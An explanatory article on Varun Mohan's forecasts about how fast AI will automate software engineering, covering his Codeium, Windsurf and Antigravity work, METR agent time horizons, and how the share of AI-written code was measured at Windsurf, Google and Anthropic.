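# Varun Mohan's predictions on how fast software engineering will be automated

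## Who is Varun Mohan, and what does he think AI will take over from engineers?

Varun Mohan is a software engineer and entrepreneur who builds AI tools for programmers. He co-founded Codeium, which later renamed itself Windsurf after its best-known product. In July 2025 he moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he leads Antigravity, a platform for AI agents that write software. In interviews since 2024 he has forecast how much code AI will write, how soon, and what work will remain for engineers. He had a commercial interest in these forecasts because he was selling AI coding tools.

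### Career

Mohan studied electrical engineering and computer science at MIT and later led Autonomy Infrastructure at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, according to Google Cloud's speaker biography, *Varun Mohan*. Self-driving cars depend on many machine-learning components that can behave unpredictably, and a bad version can hurt people on a public road, so developers rely heavily on simulation. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Windsurf with Varun Mohan*, a May 2025 podcast interview, he described applying much the same approach to AI models that write code. His team collected past changes to open-source projects that had come with tests, and rewrote the description of each change as a general instruction. They scored a new model on whether it found the right files, understood what had to change and made a correct edit, and then they ran the code.

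Mohan founded Exafunction in June 2021 with Douglas Chen, whom he had known since middle school, according to Contrary Research. Its software let customers run deep-learning programs on computers without GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by sending the work to remote machines that had them. Mohan said on Lenny's Podcast in April 2025 that by mid-2022 the company had eight people, managed more than 10,000 GPUs and had a couple of million dollars in revenue.

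Mohan and Chen based the business on a forecast that companies would keep training many different kinds of neural network, each hard to run in its own way, and would pay someone else to handle the difficulties. Then general-purpose language models improved. A company that wanted to sort customers' comments into positive and negative would now ask a general model instead of training a special one. Mohan concluded that he had been wrong, dropped the business even though it was making money, and used the company's infrastructure for a free coding assistant, Codeium.

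In November 2024 the company released Windsurf, a coding environment. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy the company for $3 billion, but the offer's exclusivity period expired (Fortune, 2025), and Google hired Mohan, Chen and part of the team instead. Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire them and license the technology, but took no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Cognition, a rival maker of coding agents, bought the rest of the company, as *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* describes.

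Google released Antigravity that November. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, called the first version "pretty much a clone of Windsurf", so Mohan was working on a similar product for a new employer. *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026), a Google blog post of 30 November 2026, still names him as Antigravity's lead.

### One small task, done three ways

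Mohan's forecasts use a few programming terms that one small task can explain. In a demonstration on Lenny's Podcast, he had Windsurf build a mock website, an Airbnb for dogs, and then supposed that he wanted to rename one item in its code from "title" to "titleString". A name like that appears in several places in a program, and if a developer misses one when changing it, the program may stop working.

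Developers make changes like this in an IDE (integrated development environment), the program in which they write, run and debug code. Without AI, a developer can search for each "title", type the new name over it and run the site to see whether anything broke. IDEs have also long had a rename command that doesn't use AI, so the task isn't a hard test of AI.

Autocomplete suggests the next few characters or lines while the developer types. In this example, the developer goes to the first "title", begins typing the new name, accepts the tool's suggestion for the rest with a keystroke, and then repeats this at the next place. Codeium began as an autocomplete tool that completed up to about four lines at a time. Mohan said users may accept only 30% of such suggestions and still not find the tool annoying, because they learn when to ignore it.

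A coding agent takes a whole task in plain language, such as renaming "title" to "titleString" everywhere and checking that the site still loads. It searches the project, edits each file, runs the site, and tries again if an error appears. It needs much the same tools as a person, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Antigravity's agents as having access to the editor, the terminal (a window for typed commands) and a web browser. Mohan's own demonstration fell between autocomplete and handing over the whole task. He changed the name once by hand and told Windsurf to continue. It found and changed the other instances, and the page still loaded.

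However code is written, it becomes committed code only when the developer saves it to the project's shared history, where colleagues can build on it. A suggestion that a developer accepts and deletes a minute later is never committed. The demonstration also shows why AI's share of code is hard to forecast. Mohan typed the new name once and the software typed it everywhere else, so counting characters would attribute most of the change to AI, even though Mohan alone decided to make it.

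### What to solve, how to solve it, and solving it

Mohan distinguishes typing from deciding throughout his account of the profession. When Lenny Rachitsky, the podcast's host, asked what coding would look like in the next few years, Mohan divided an engineer's work into deciding what to solve, deciding how to solve it, and solving it.

For example, if a bank is losing customers halfway through its sign-up form, deciding what to solve means noticing the loss and judging that it matters more than the other complaints on the list. Deciding how to solve it means choosing a remedy that fits the bank's existing systems, such as saving half-finished forms so customers can return to them. Solving it means writing the code and getting it to run.

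Mohan expected AI to handle the "vast majority, if not all" of solving the problem. On the podcast he offered little support for this beyond a growing conviction among people in the field, but his description a month later of testing models gives a better reason. Because code can be run, a developer who has good tests for a task can find out within minutes whether a model has done it, and can repeat this across thousands of projects. No comparable test exists for whether the bank should have been working on its sign-up form at all. Mohan did not make that connection himself, though it fits the order in which he expected AI to take over the parts of the job.

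He was more guarded about deciding how. He said AI would come "closer and closer" to doing this, provided that it deeply understood the organisation and its code. That is a large condition. Mohan said that Dell, a customer, had a single code base of over 100 million lines, which he put at more than 1.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That was about a thousand times more than the models of the time could take in at once, so Windsurf ran separate models to pick out the relevant passages first. Even perfect retrieval would find only what somebody had written down, and the reason a bank's engineers avoid a certain old database may be known to only two people. By April 2026, in Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind's Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026), Mohan was advising builders to bet that a model would eventually do for itself whatever they had built around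 it, which suggests that he was no longer so guarded.

In Mohan's account, people still choose what to solve. He presented this as good news because engineers would spend their time on the most important business problems, which is what companies wanted from them in the first place. But his division between what to solve and how to solve it is unclear. In the same answer he said engineering is heading towards, among other things, making "the right technical decisions", which are surely part of deciding how. Perhaps he meant that AI would make the routine technical decisions and leave people the few that are hard to reverse. He did not say, and the answer matters a lot to senior engineers, who spend much of their time on such decisions.

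The work that AI leaves to people will not necessarily stay with engineers. Windsurf's developers largely decided what to build because they were building for other developers, and the company had no pure product managers on its core engineering side. Mohan acknowledged that a company like Uber would need a different arrangement because its engineers are not its typical customers. He also told Rachitsky, with some pride, that Windsurf's head of partnerships, who had never built software before, had made a portal for partners instead of buying one. In that case, the person who knew what problem to solve could build a small internal tool without an engineer.

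### "Well over 90%"

Mohan gave his best-known figure in passing, while explaining why his company had built its own IDE. He said that, with AI improving as it was, "AI was probably going to write well over 90% of the software". Developers would shift to reviewing the AI's output, so their IDE ought to look different from one designed for typing code. Lenny's Newsletter's *Building a magical AI code editor used by over 1 million developers*, the official page for the episode, rounds the figure to 90% and presents it as Mohan's belief about the future.

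Mohan gave no date for this forecast. Rachitsky remarked that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had recently said the same thing, and asked about the next few years. Mohan answered by dividing the job into parts. Without a date, the forecast is hard to disprove, because if AI writes half of all software in 2030, the share could still reach 90% later. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. On the podcast Mohan spoke of "software", but in the May interview with The Pragmatic Engineer he treated Amodei's prediction as being about committed code. He agreed that it would come true and asked, "so what?" He argued that developers do much besides writing code, so even a very high share need not mean that AI is doing most of the job.

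Mohan's teams went on to build products that fit his picture of the developer as reviewer. Windsurf had special screens for reviewing an agent's changes. Google's launch post for Antigravity describes "Artifacts", outputs that let a user check an agent's logic at a glance and comment on it, as in a shared document, while the agent keeps working.

Whether users will review the code is less certain. While building a toy website in a podcast demonstration, Mohan said that he was not going to read all the code Windsurf was generating, and that with a live preview of the site a user might not need to look at code at all. Skipping the review matters little for a toy website, but only someone who reads the code is likely to catch a fault that has not yet caused a visible problem.

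In May he came closer to reconciling the two. He thought that people who deal only with the finished application and plain English will be able to build some software, but that software that uses a database heavily or must run fast under load will need someone who can work on the code directly. He had seen agents go astray and make a string of senseless changes. When that happens, a developer can find the step that went wrong and return to the last one that worked. Users who cannot read code can't do this, and Mohan described them as being in "a state of helplessness".

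Near the end of the Lenny's Podcast interview, Mohan said that most of his predictions about the field would probably be wrong, and recommended that listeners try the tools for themselves. He had reason to be cautious, having already abandoned a company's whole premise because its forecast had failed. He then predicted that over the next year, people who took full advantage of AI tools would gain a tremendous edge over colleagues who did not know the tools existed.

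### Degrees, agency and taste

Asked whether he would still send a niece or nephew to study computer science, Mohan leaned towards yes. He saw the subject as training in solving problems under constraints, such as the speed of memory or how much a processor can compute in a second. He had studied parallel computing in Julia, a programming language he thought was no longer very popular, but the principles were still useful. Few developers touch an operating system's scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, but those who have studied it have a better idea of why their application is slow.

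Mohan made this point more sharply to The Pragmatic Engineer. He said Windsurf's best engineers could open a compiled program, the low-level form that a machine runs, and find the function where parts of the program were interfering with each other. He thought such engineers would always be valuable, but that the skill of an engineer who wanted only to build "the most boilerplate website" would lose value over time. This fits his forecast, since a standard website requires few decisions and nearly all the work is implementation. But beginners have traditionally learned to make engineering decisions by first doing a lot of routine work, and Mohan did not explain where they would learn this once AI did that work for them.

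He also recommended agency, by which he meant the drive to find something worth building and get it built without waiting for instructions. He thought schools rewarded the opposite, with students following well-defined paths through problem sets and then taking jobs at large companies where someone tells them where to put a pixel. The official episode page describes agency as "the most undervalued and important skill in the AI era". Mohan himself was milder, calling it "maybe a little bit undervalued" and conceding that most software jobs did not select for it.

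Windsurf's hiring gives some idea of how seriously Mohan took his own advice. The company let candidates use AI tools in interviews and counted a dislike of them against a candidate, but it also brought people in to reason at a whiteboard. It worried about candidates who could solve a hard problem only by putting it into ChatGPT.

Mohan and Rachitsky discussed taste for only a few sentences, though other people have since made much of it. Mohan had just told Windsurf to turn part of the dog website red, and the result was hideous. Rachitsky joked that this is what happens when there are no more designers. Mohan replied that perhaps people should study great taste, which he called very hard.

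## How soon did he expect coding agents to arrive, and what did he advise others to build?

Mohan made his clearest dated forecast about coding agents in May 2024, when he told the trade publication Datanami (now BigDATAwire) that large-scale autonomous agents would probably not replace the existing way of developing software within a year, "despite the existing hysteria". He still expected AI to take on increasingly high-level tasks, and he thought the next five years would be "very crazy" (*Has Codeium Cracked the Code for AI Assistants?*, 2024).

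At the time, Codeium completed lines of code and answered questions about a code base, but a developer could not tell it to create, test and release a program that fit into the company's existing code. Mohan said its output needed strict human oversight because language models make things up.

His engineers were already working on agents before the start of 2024, he told The Pragmatic Engineer in 2025, but for many months the agents didn't work. The company didn't release them but kept trying, because it expected the underlying models to improve. By the middle of 2024, Mohan said, he thought they would soon be good enough. Other accounts fit these dates. In a late 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Windsurf*, he said the company had spent nine months to a year on the research behind Cascade, Windsurf's agent. The Windsurf editor took about three months to build, according to AIM Research's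 *For Varun Mohan, Insights Are Always Depreciating*, and came out that November.

Within a few months of dismissing the hysteria, Mohan committed his company to selling an agent. The two positions are compatible, since an agent that edits several files while a developer watches needs far less ability than one that changes how whole companies make software. He made the May 2024 forecast publicly before the event, but described his mid-2024 judgement only after Windsurf had succeeded, when hindsight could have affected his memory.

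Mohan gave his team only part of the credit for Cascade working when its predecessors had not. The team had become better at finding the relevant parts of a large code base and had built models that made edits quickly. But he said the company could not have released the product if the outside models it relied on for planning had not improved.

In a June 2025 podcast interview, Mohan almost certainly said that agents were not yet good enough to write to a database without human supervision, and that people did not grasp how different models' abilities would be in six months. 20VC's *Windsurf Founder on Will Model Companies Own the App Layer* (2025) quotes both remarks but does not name the speakers.

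### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measurements of agents' progress come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR's researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of many tasks, have an agent attempt the tasks, and fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human would need. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

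OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models in the spring of 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR figures that the forum user tdo (2025) cited in *tdko's Shortform*. For an 80% chance of success, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes. Mohan was right, then, that agents would not take over within the year. A year after his forecast, developers could hand over a job of about an hour, but they had to check the result and often redo it.

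Agents have since become much more capable. By late 2026, the length of tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every four months, according to METR data reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, starting from GPT-5, models would be able to complete tasks of roughly 30 hours, or nearly four working days, by November 2026.

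That figure is an extrapolation, and direct measurements at such lengths are poor. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to judge its limit. METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement than on coding, as Newsroom America reported. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research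 group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Few of these failures concern ordinary programming, but they suggest that agents in late 2026 are weakest at roughly the work Mohan expected people to keep, which is deciding what is worth doing.

At Google's I/O conference in May 2026, Mohan demonstrated the core of an operating system built by several agents working in parallel in Antigravity 2.0, at a stated computing cost of under $1,000. He then ran a clone of the video game Doom on it. This would have been hard to imagine from Codeium in 2024, but the task suits agents because programmers have documented operating systems thoroughly and anyone can see whether the game runs.

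By 30 November 2026, Schneider was introducing Mohan on Google's blog as explaining how autonomous agents "are transforming software engineering". Mohan's five-year forecast runs until May 2029. "Very crazy" is too vague to be wrong, but his more specific prediction, that AI would do higher- and higher-level tasks, has come true in half that time.

### Cutting 100 hours to one

Mohan also gave his company a target of reducing the time needed to build software by 99%. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that the reduction was probably 20% before Windsurf and over 40% after it. A project that once took 100 hours would take 80 hours with a 20% reduction, less than 60 hours with a reduction of over 40%, and one hour at the 99% target.

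| Reduction in time | Hours left | Output per hour, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before Windsurf) | 80 | 1.25 times |
| 40% (after Windsurf) | 60 | 1.67 times |
| 99% (the goal) | 1 | 100 times |

Going from 20% to 40% cut the project from 80 hours to 60, which made the work only a third faster, even though it covered about a quarter of the percentage points between 20% and 99%. Reaching 99% would mean cutting the remaining 60 hours to one, making the work 60 times faster. Mohan himself said that the company was still "60x away". If every later improvement were proportionally as large as the one he credited to Windsurf, reaching the goal would take about 14 more.

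He did not say how he arrived at 20% and 40%, and his figures varied. A few weeks earlier he had told Lenny's Newsletter that the company was seeing productivity improvements of "over 30, maybe close to 40%". If he meant output per hour, a 40% rise would cut the time a task takes by only 29%.

The goal also requires much more than faster coding. Mohan told a conference in June 2025 that developers spend only about 20 to 30% of their time writing code (VentureBeat, 2025). A tool that wrote all the code instantly would still leave 70 to 80 of the 100 hours. By his numbers, even the 40% cut must have come partly from debugging, reviewing and testing, and a 99% cut would require AI to do nearly all of that work. People would also have to spend less time agreeing on what they want, which no coding tool controls.

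Measured gains in 2026 are large but much smaller than this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used one of two Claude models to speed up a program for training AI. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. It would take seven successive gains of that size to turn 60 hours into one. The pilot also covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure. Newsroom America reported that another METR study from the same month suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

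Google has advertised a speedup closer to the goal. *Agent Factory Recap* (Lador, 2026), a Google Cloud post about Antigravity 2.0, has "100X engineering" in its title, which would mean a 99% cut in time. The phrase is promotional and isn't a measured result comparable to METR's figures.

### Why work built around a model loses value

Mohan expects models to keep improving, and his advice to other companies follows from that. The labs that train the models will improve them regardless of what the companies building on them do. Much of what those companies build makes up for something the current model does badly.

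Suppose a model loses track of a job after ten steps, and a start-up writes software that cuts every job into five-step pieces. Customers will pay for this until a new model can manage fifty steps. Then the software is worthless, and it may make the product worse by preventing the model from planning the whole job. The start-up would have done better to build what developers would need once models could manage fifty steps, such as a quick way to check long jobs.

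Mohan has said in increasingly strong terms that companies' ideas and products lose value over time. In 2025 he said on Lightcone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator, that "every single insight we have is a depreciating insight", as quoted by AIM Research, meaning that a company has to keep having new ones. In June 2025 he told VentureBeat's conference that each big jump in the models "demands a major product rethink". By April 2026 he was calling anything built around a model a "massively depreciating asset", according to Kleiner Perkins. In the same conversation, Kevin Hou, who had followed him from Windsurf to Google, advised builders not to put rigid structures around the model.

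The 2026 version leaves out his earlier claim that some things built around a model keep their value. In April 2025 he told Lenny's Newsletter that Windsurf left high-level planning mostly to Anthropic's models, because he could think of no reason why his company would be better at it. But he thought Windsurf could stay ahead at finding and editing code, because it had data that the big laboratories lacked. Its users gave it tens of millions of pieces of feedback an hour, and it saw their unfinished code, whereas code on the internet is mostly complete.

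Perhaps he changed his mind as models improved. One of the unattributed remarks in the 20VC interview raises the possibility that models could one day hold a company's whole code base in memory, which would make much of Windsurf's search work unnecessary. He had also moved to Google, which trains its own models and gains if other companies believe there is little point in building much on top of them. The argument may still be correct, but by 2026 his own business no longer depended on products built on top of models.

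At Windsurf, Mohan turned the idea into a rule that the company should make its existing product "look silly" every six to 12 months. Close to half the engineers worked on projects that users had not seen, many of which were three to nine months from release. Mohan said he would be fine with half of the company's bets failing. One failed bet was Forge, a code-review tool from around the beginning of 2024 that people didn't find useful enough to adopt.

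### From GPU software to plug-in to editor

Mohan's companies had changed direction in this way twice before he joined Google. The first time, in 2022, the company switched from GPU software to Codeium, a coding assistant, after general-purpose models had weakened the forecast behind the GPU business. According to AIM Research, the company had raised $28 million and was not losing customers, yet it dropped the GPU product in a weekend and released the assistant two months later. Mohan admitted that the first version was "materially worse than GitHub Copilot", Microsoft's rival tool, and that its only advantage was being free.

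How far ahead he was looking is less clear. Mohan dates the decision to the middle of 2022, but BigDATAwire placed it after ChatGPT's release late that year, when many other founders were reaching the same conclusion. The company's earlier technology had failed as a product, but it became the foundation for Codeium, which the company could afford to give away because its engineers already knew how to run models cheaply.

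The second change came in 2024, when the company moved from plug-ins for other companies' IDEs to an IDE of its own. As a plug-in, Codeium could do only what the host program allowed. For example, Microsoft's VS Code offered no way to display the changes Codeium proposed to existing code, so the company's engineers had the plug-in draw a picture of the new code beside the cursor. Mohan told Latent Space that good engineers were spending their time "fighting against the system". His colleague Anshul added that an agent would understand what a developer wanted much better if it could follow which files they opened, what they edited and which commands they ran.

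This change was a clearer case of building for future models, because a cramped display is enough for autocomplete but not for an agent that edits ten files. It also counts against the strongest form of the advice. When the company moved its suggestions from VS Code to Windsurf, users accepted three times as many of them, and Mohan told Lenny's Newsletter that the models were the same. All of that gain came from software built around the model. That software may well have been a depreciating asset, but it was very valuable at the time.

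### Did the advice pay?

At VentureBeat's conference in June 2025, Mohan said a company could fail by moving too slowly, but also by "projecting too far out" and having nothing people need now. His own company's agents of early 2024 would have been an example of the second mistake if it had released them. It kept a few people working on agents while autocomplete brought in customers, and released them when the models were ready. This is more useful guidance than "build for future models" alone, although someone still has to judge when the models are ready.

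The founders of the rival editor Cursor took that risk earlier, introducing an editor designed for AI in early 2023, nearly two years before Windsurf. According to the venture capital firm a16z, it drew 11 comments on the forum Hacker News, remained a niche product for much of the year and then grew very fast in 2024. Windsurf started later but still gained a million users within about four months. Mohan thought he tended to be late. He told Lenny's Newsletter that he and his co-founder often wished they had made a decision a couple of months sooner.

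Windsurf's sale is ambiguous evidence. Google left the product behind, which is roughly what one would expect if the product was losing value while the ability to build the next one was not. But Cognition bought the product, brand and customers, according to the research firm Sacra, so at least one well-informed buyer thought they were worth having. Cognition did not disclose the price, which would have been better evidence of how much value the product had kept.

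Antigravity has followed the six-to-12-month rule closely. Willison (2025) noted in *Google Antigravity* that at its launch in November 2025 it looked at first like another copy of VS Code, though it had a separate screen for managing agents. Gergely reported that Google redesigned it six months later and moved the IDE into a separate application, so the editor that Mohan had bet his company on in 2024 was no longer the centre of his product. In November 2026 Google added a layout for research, writing and data work, and said that tens of thousands of its non-engineering employees used Antigravity every week, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds a Knowledge Work Layout to Its Antigravity AI App* (2026).

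Those are Google's own staff, so the figure is weak evidence of how Antigravity is doing against its rivals. Google can afford to discard a product every six months because it has other income and trains the models itself. A start-up that follows the same advice has to find customers again each time, with whatever money it has left.

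## How much code did AI write for his users, and how was it counted?

Mohan's company kept advertising the share of its users' code that AI had written, even as its products changed. Codeium (2024) put the share at over 44% in its January funding announcement. By April 2025, Mohan's speaker biography for the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, put it at over 53%. A few months later, the company was telling customers to expect at least 85%, according to Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written*, a page that explains Windsurf's measure.

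| Date | Share attributed to AI | Who gave the figure | Whose code |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Over 44% of newly committed code | Codeium, in a press release | More than 300,000 individual users |
| May 2024 | About 45% of committed code | Mohan, paraphrased by BigDATAwire | Customers |
| April 2025 | Over 53% of committed software | Mohan's biography for the RAISE Summit | "Thousands of companies" |
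| June 2025 | Over half of committed code | VentureBeat, reporting on Mohan's talk | All users |
| After 12 June 2025 | 85% or more, often 95% or more | Cognition | What customers should expect |
| After 12 June 2025 | 94% | Cognition | Windsurf's own staff |

All of these figures come from Mohan or his company, and they describe people who had chosen to use its tools. Developers who dislike AI suggestions tend to stop using such a product and so drop out of the count. The 44% figure was for individuals and the 53% figure was for companies, so some of that rise may reflect the difference between the two groups. The much larger jump in the summer of 2025 came mostly from a change in the company's counting method.

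### 45% of what?

In May 2024, Mohan said that Codeium wrote about 45% of the code its customers committed, and that they had left this code unedited. BigDATAwire first reported that customers committed 45% of the code Codeium generated, but later ran a correction.

The two claims sound alike, but one can be true when the other is false. Suppose Codeium generates 1,000 lines in a month and the developers commit 450 of them, or 45%. If they also commit another 4,550 lines that they typed themselves, AI wrote 9% of the code they committed. If they typed 550 lines, AI wrote 45%. The article's first version would have been true in both cases, but Mohan's claim would have been true only in the second.

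The mistaken version resembles an acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users accept, which many toolmakers report. Cognition argues that a company can easily inflate an acceptance rate by offering shorter suggestions, or by offering them only when the user is nearly certain to accept. Users would then lose less certain but still useful suggestions. Windsurf said it could raise its own measure, the percentage of code written (PCW), only by improving the product.

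### How PCW works

Windsurf calculated PCW each time a developer committed code, using the formula

PCW = 100 × W / (W + D)

W is the number of new bytes from AI output that the developer accepted, and D is the number of new bytes the developer typed. A byte is one character in most code. Bytes count only if they are still present when the developer commits the code. For example, if the AI writes 5,000 bytes and the developer deletes 4,000 before committing, W is 1,000. If the developer rewrites part of the AI's output by hand, the rewritten bytes count toward D.

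The count excludes large copy-pastes and file moves. This is sensible, since a developer who moves a 50,000-byte file to another folder has not written 50,000 bytes. It also means PCW is a share of the code the company could attribute to either the AI or the developer, which may be less than all the code in the commit.

Windsurf did not track code after it was committed. If a developer committed 1,000 bytes from the AI on Monday and replaced half of them with 500 typed bytes on Wednesday, AI would have written half of the surviving code. But PCW for the week would be 67%, because Monday's 1,000 bytes would stay in W. The company believed such rewriting happened, but said users had told it this was very infrequent.

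### The change of 12 June 2025

For the first seven months after Windsurf's release, PCW excluded code written by Cascade, Windsurf's agent. The company had not built a way to track Cascade's edits, so it credited them to neither the AI nor the developer and counted only accepted autocomplete suggestions in W. On 12 June 2025, the company began adding accepted agent edits to W.

Take an invented commit with 400 bytes from autocomplete, 9,000 from the agent and 600 that the developer typed.

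| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI bytes (W) | 400 | 9,400 |
| Typed bytes (D) | 600 | 600 |
| Bytes left out | 9,000 | 0 |
| PCW | 40% | 94% |

The commit is the same in both columns. Under the old rule, the 40% covers only a tenth of the code. Cognition acknowledges that the change made customers' figures "increase dramatically overnight", so the jump is not evidence that AI wrote more code on 13 June than on 11 June. It does show that agents were already writing a lot of code that nobody was counting.

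Under the old rule, PCW could fall even when the AI's share of the code did not. A developer who types 600 bytes and accepts 600 from autocomplete has a PCW of 50%. If the agent then takes over 400 of those autocomplete bytes, the AI still writes half the code, but PCW falls to 25%. The 53% in Mohan's biography was probably calculated under this rule. If so, the biography was wrong to call it a share of "all committed software", and the true share was higher. VentureBeat was still reporting "over half" from a conference held after the rule changed. The two figures from 2024 don't have this problem because Cascade did not yet exist.

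The new rule is better, because a measure of AI-written code should include what the agent writes. But it also raised every customer's score without any improvement in the product, which the company had said PCW would prevent. Anyone who compared 53% in April with 94% in the summer without knowing about the change would have greatly overestimated how fast AI's share of the code was growing. By the new count, Windsurf's own staff had already reached the "well over 90%" that Mohan had forecast that spring.

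The company also published its staff's figures for each product, which help to separate the effect of agents from the effect of the new rule. In the two products with the agent, PCW was 95% (the Windsurf editor) and 94% (the plug-in for JetBrains, another family of IDEs). In the older plug-ins, which had no agent, it was 41%. The overall figure was 94%, so the older plug-ins can have supplied only a few per cent of the code counted. The 41% is close to what Codeium advertised in 2024, which suggests that autocomplete's share had hardly changed and that nearly all the growth came from agents.

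### What a high PCW leaves out

The main weakness of PCW, which Cognition acknowledges, is that AI tends to write boilerplate, the routine code that most programs need, while developers write the core logic, which is short but takes a disproportionate amount of time. The company says there is often ten or a hundred times as much boilerplate as related core logic. At those ratios, if AI wrote all the boilerplate and none of the core logic, PCW would be between 91% and 99%. A score of 94% is therefore possible even if developers wrote all the core logic.

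PCW also counts documentation as code, and agents produce a lot of it. Neither the developer nor the agent gets credit for deleting obsolete code, which is often the most useful thing a developer does in a week. Toy projects can distort an organisation's figure, especially during a trial, when people test the tool on unimportant work. New users also tend to rely heavily on the agent at first, so their scores start high and later settle.

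The company's claim that it "cannot really game" PCW is too strong. It points out that giving users shorter results would lower W, but by the same logic, longer results would raise it. Suppose a developer types 600 bytes and the agent finishes the task with 2,000. PCW is 77%. If the agent instead used 9,000 bytes to do the same job, PCW would be 94%, and the developer would have more code to maintain. This could happen without Windsurf intending it, because the outside models it relied on could start writing longer code.

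For these reasons the company recommended using PCW to track the direction of change over weeks, alongside other evidence. It warned that two organisations with the same score could see quite different gains, and it estimated that the typical productivity gain was only about half of PCW. Mohan was less careful when he told VentureBeat's conference that the percentage of code written could be "tied directly to internal engineering performance". The company intended PCW for comparisons such as a team's July and September scores, and advised against using it as an absolute measure, as in a speaker biography that gives one number for thousands of companies.

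### Google's count

Google, Mohan's current employer, has published its own measurements of the share of its new code that comes from AI. The share was more than a quarter in October 2024, according to McKenna's *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (2024). It reached 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", as quoted in Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026).

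Particle.news' *Google Says AI Now Generates 75% of Its New Code* (2026) pointed out that Google has not defined how it measures the share. Google could be counting characters, lines or whole changes, and it may differ from Windsurf in how it treats code that an engineer has partly rewritten. The pattern at the two companies is similar, though. The share for Windsurf's staff was 41% without agents and about 95% with them, and Google's share tripled while its engineers, by Pichai's account, moved from prompting an AI to supervising teams of agents.

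The figure has also changed as people repeated it, much as Mohan's did in 2024. Pichai's claim was about new code, but in a talk about how engineers can thrive alongside AI, two leads of Google's developer intelligence team said AI writes three quarters of "all code" at the company. They probably meant new code too, because Google has been accumulating code since the 1990s and AI cannot have written three quarters of that. Later in the talk, they advised managers to stop measuring lines of code.

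By October 2026 Pichai no longer found the old 25% figure useful. When the host of the Big Technology Podcast asked him to update it, he called it "like meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every piece of code Google touches, *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* reported (Dominguez, 2026). An agent might draft a plan, an engineer might type a line that follows from it, and another agent might then test the line. A manager learns very little from crediting that line to the engineer who typed it. Pichai preferred to cite rollbacks, cases in which engineers undo a change after it has gone in. These had fallen by a third in the four weeks since the launch of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. Rollbacks are closer to what a company cares about, but some faults take longer than four weeks to appear.

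### 90% and 100% at the AI laboratories

Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025, and Mohan agreed. That autumn Amodei said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and then, when his interviewer pressed him, that it was true "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the forecast had not come true. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared code, with around 90% on a minority of teams. The estimate draws on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, not on a count of lines, so the 50% could be some way off.

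The analysis is most useful on the question of which code to count. It suggests that AI's share at Anthropic would be closer to 90% if the count included all useful code, such as scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. Suppose an engineer has AI write 2,000 lines of temporary scripts for an experiment and then merges 200 lines, half of them written by AI. AI wrote 50% of the merged code but about 95% of all the code. Amodei and his critics could have been describing the same work but counting different code.

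Redwood Research also argues that AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, which raises AI's share of code without replacing much human work. An engineer who still types the same 100 lines of essential code might now also ask AI for a 900-line web page to display the results, a page nobody would have bothered to write before. AI would then have written 90% of the engineer's code, even though the engineer types as much as before. The same objection applies to PCW.

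By January 2026, some engineers were saying that AI wrote all of their code. Nolan (2026) reported two such claims in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for over two months, and an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also said 100%. Both men worked for companies that sell coding agents, and each figure was a share of one engineer's output. Cherny's output included 27 pull requests in one day, which would average about 22 minutes each if he spent ten hours on them.

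Cherny put the share across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%" as well, but a company spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70% and 90%. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) records that Amodei had given nearly the same range, "70, 80, 90 percent", the previous September. The share may have barely moved in four months, but more likely nobody was quoting a precise measurement. The spokesperson also said that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Fortune (2026) reports that by June, Cherny was telling a conference that the figure was 100%.

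### Estimates from outside the companies

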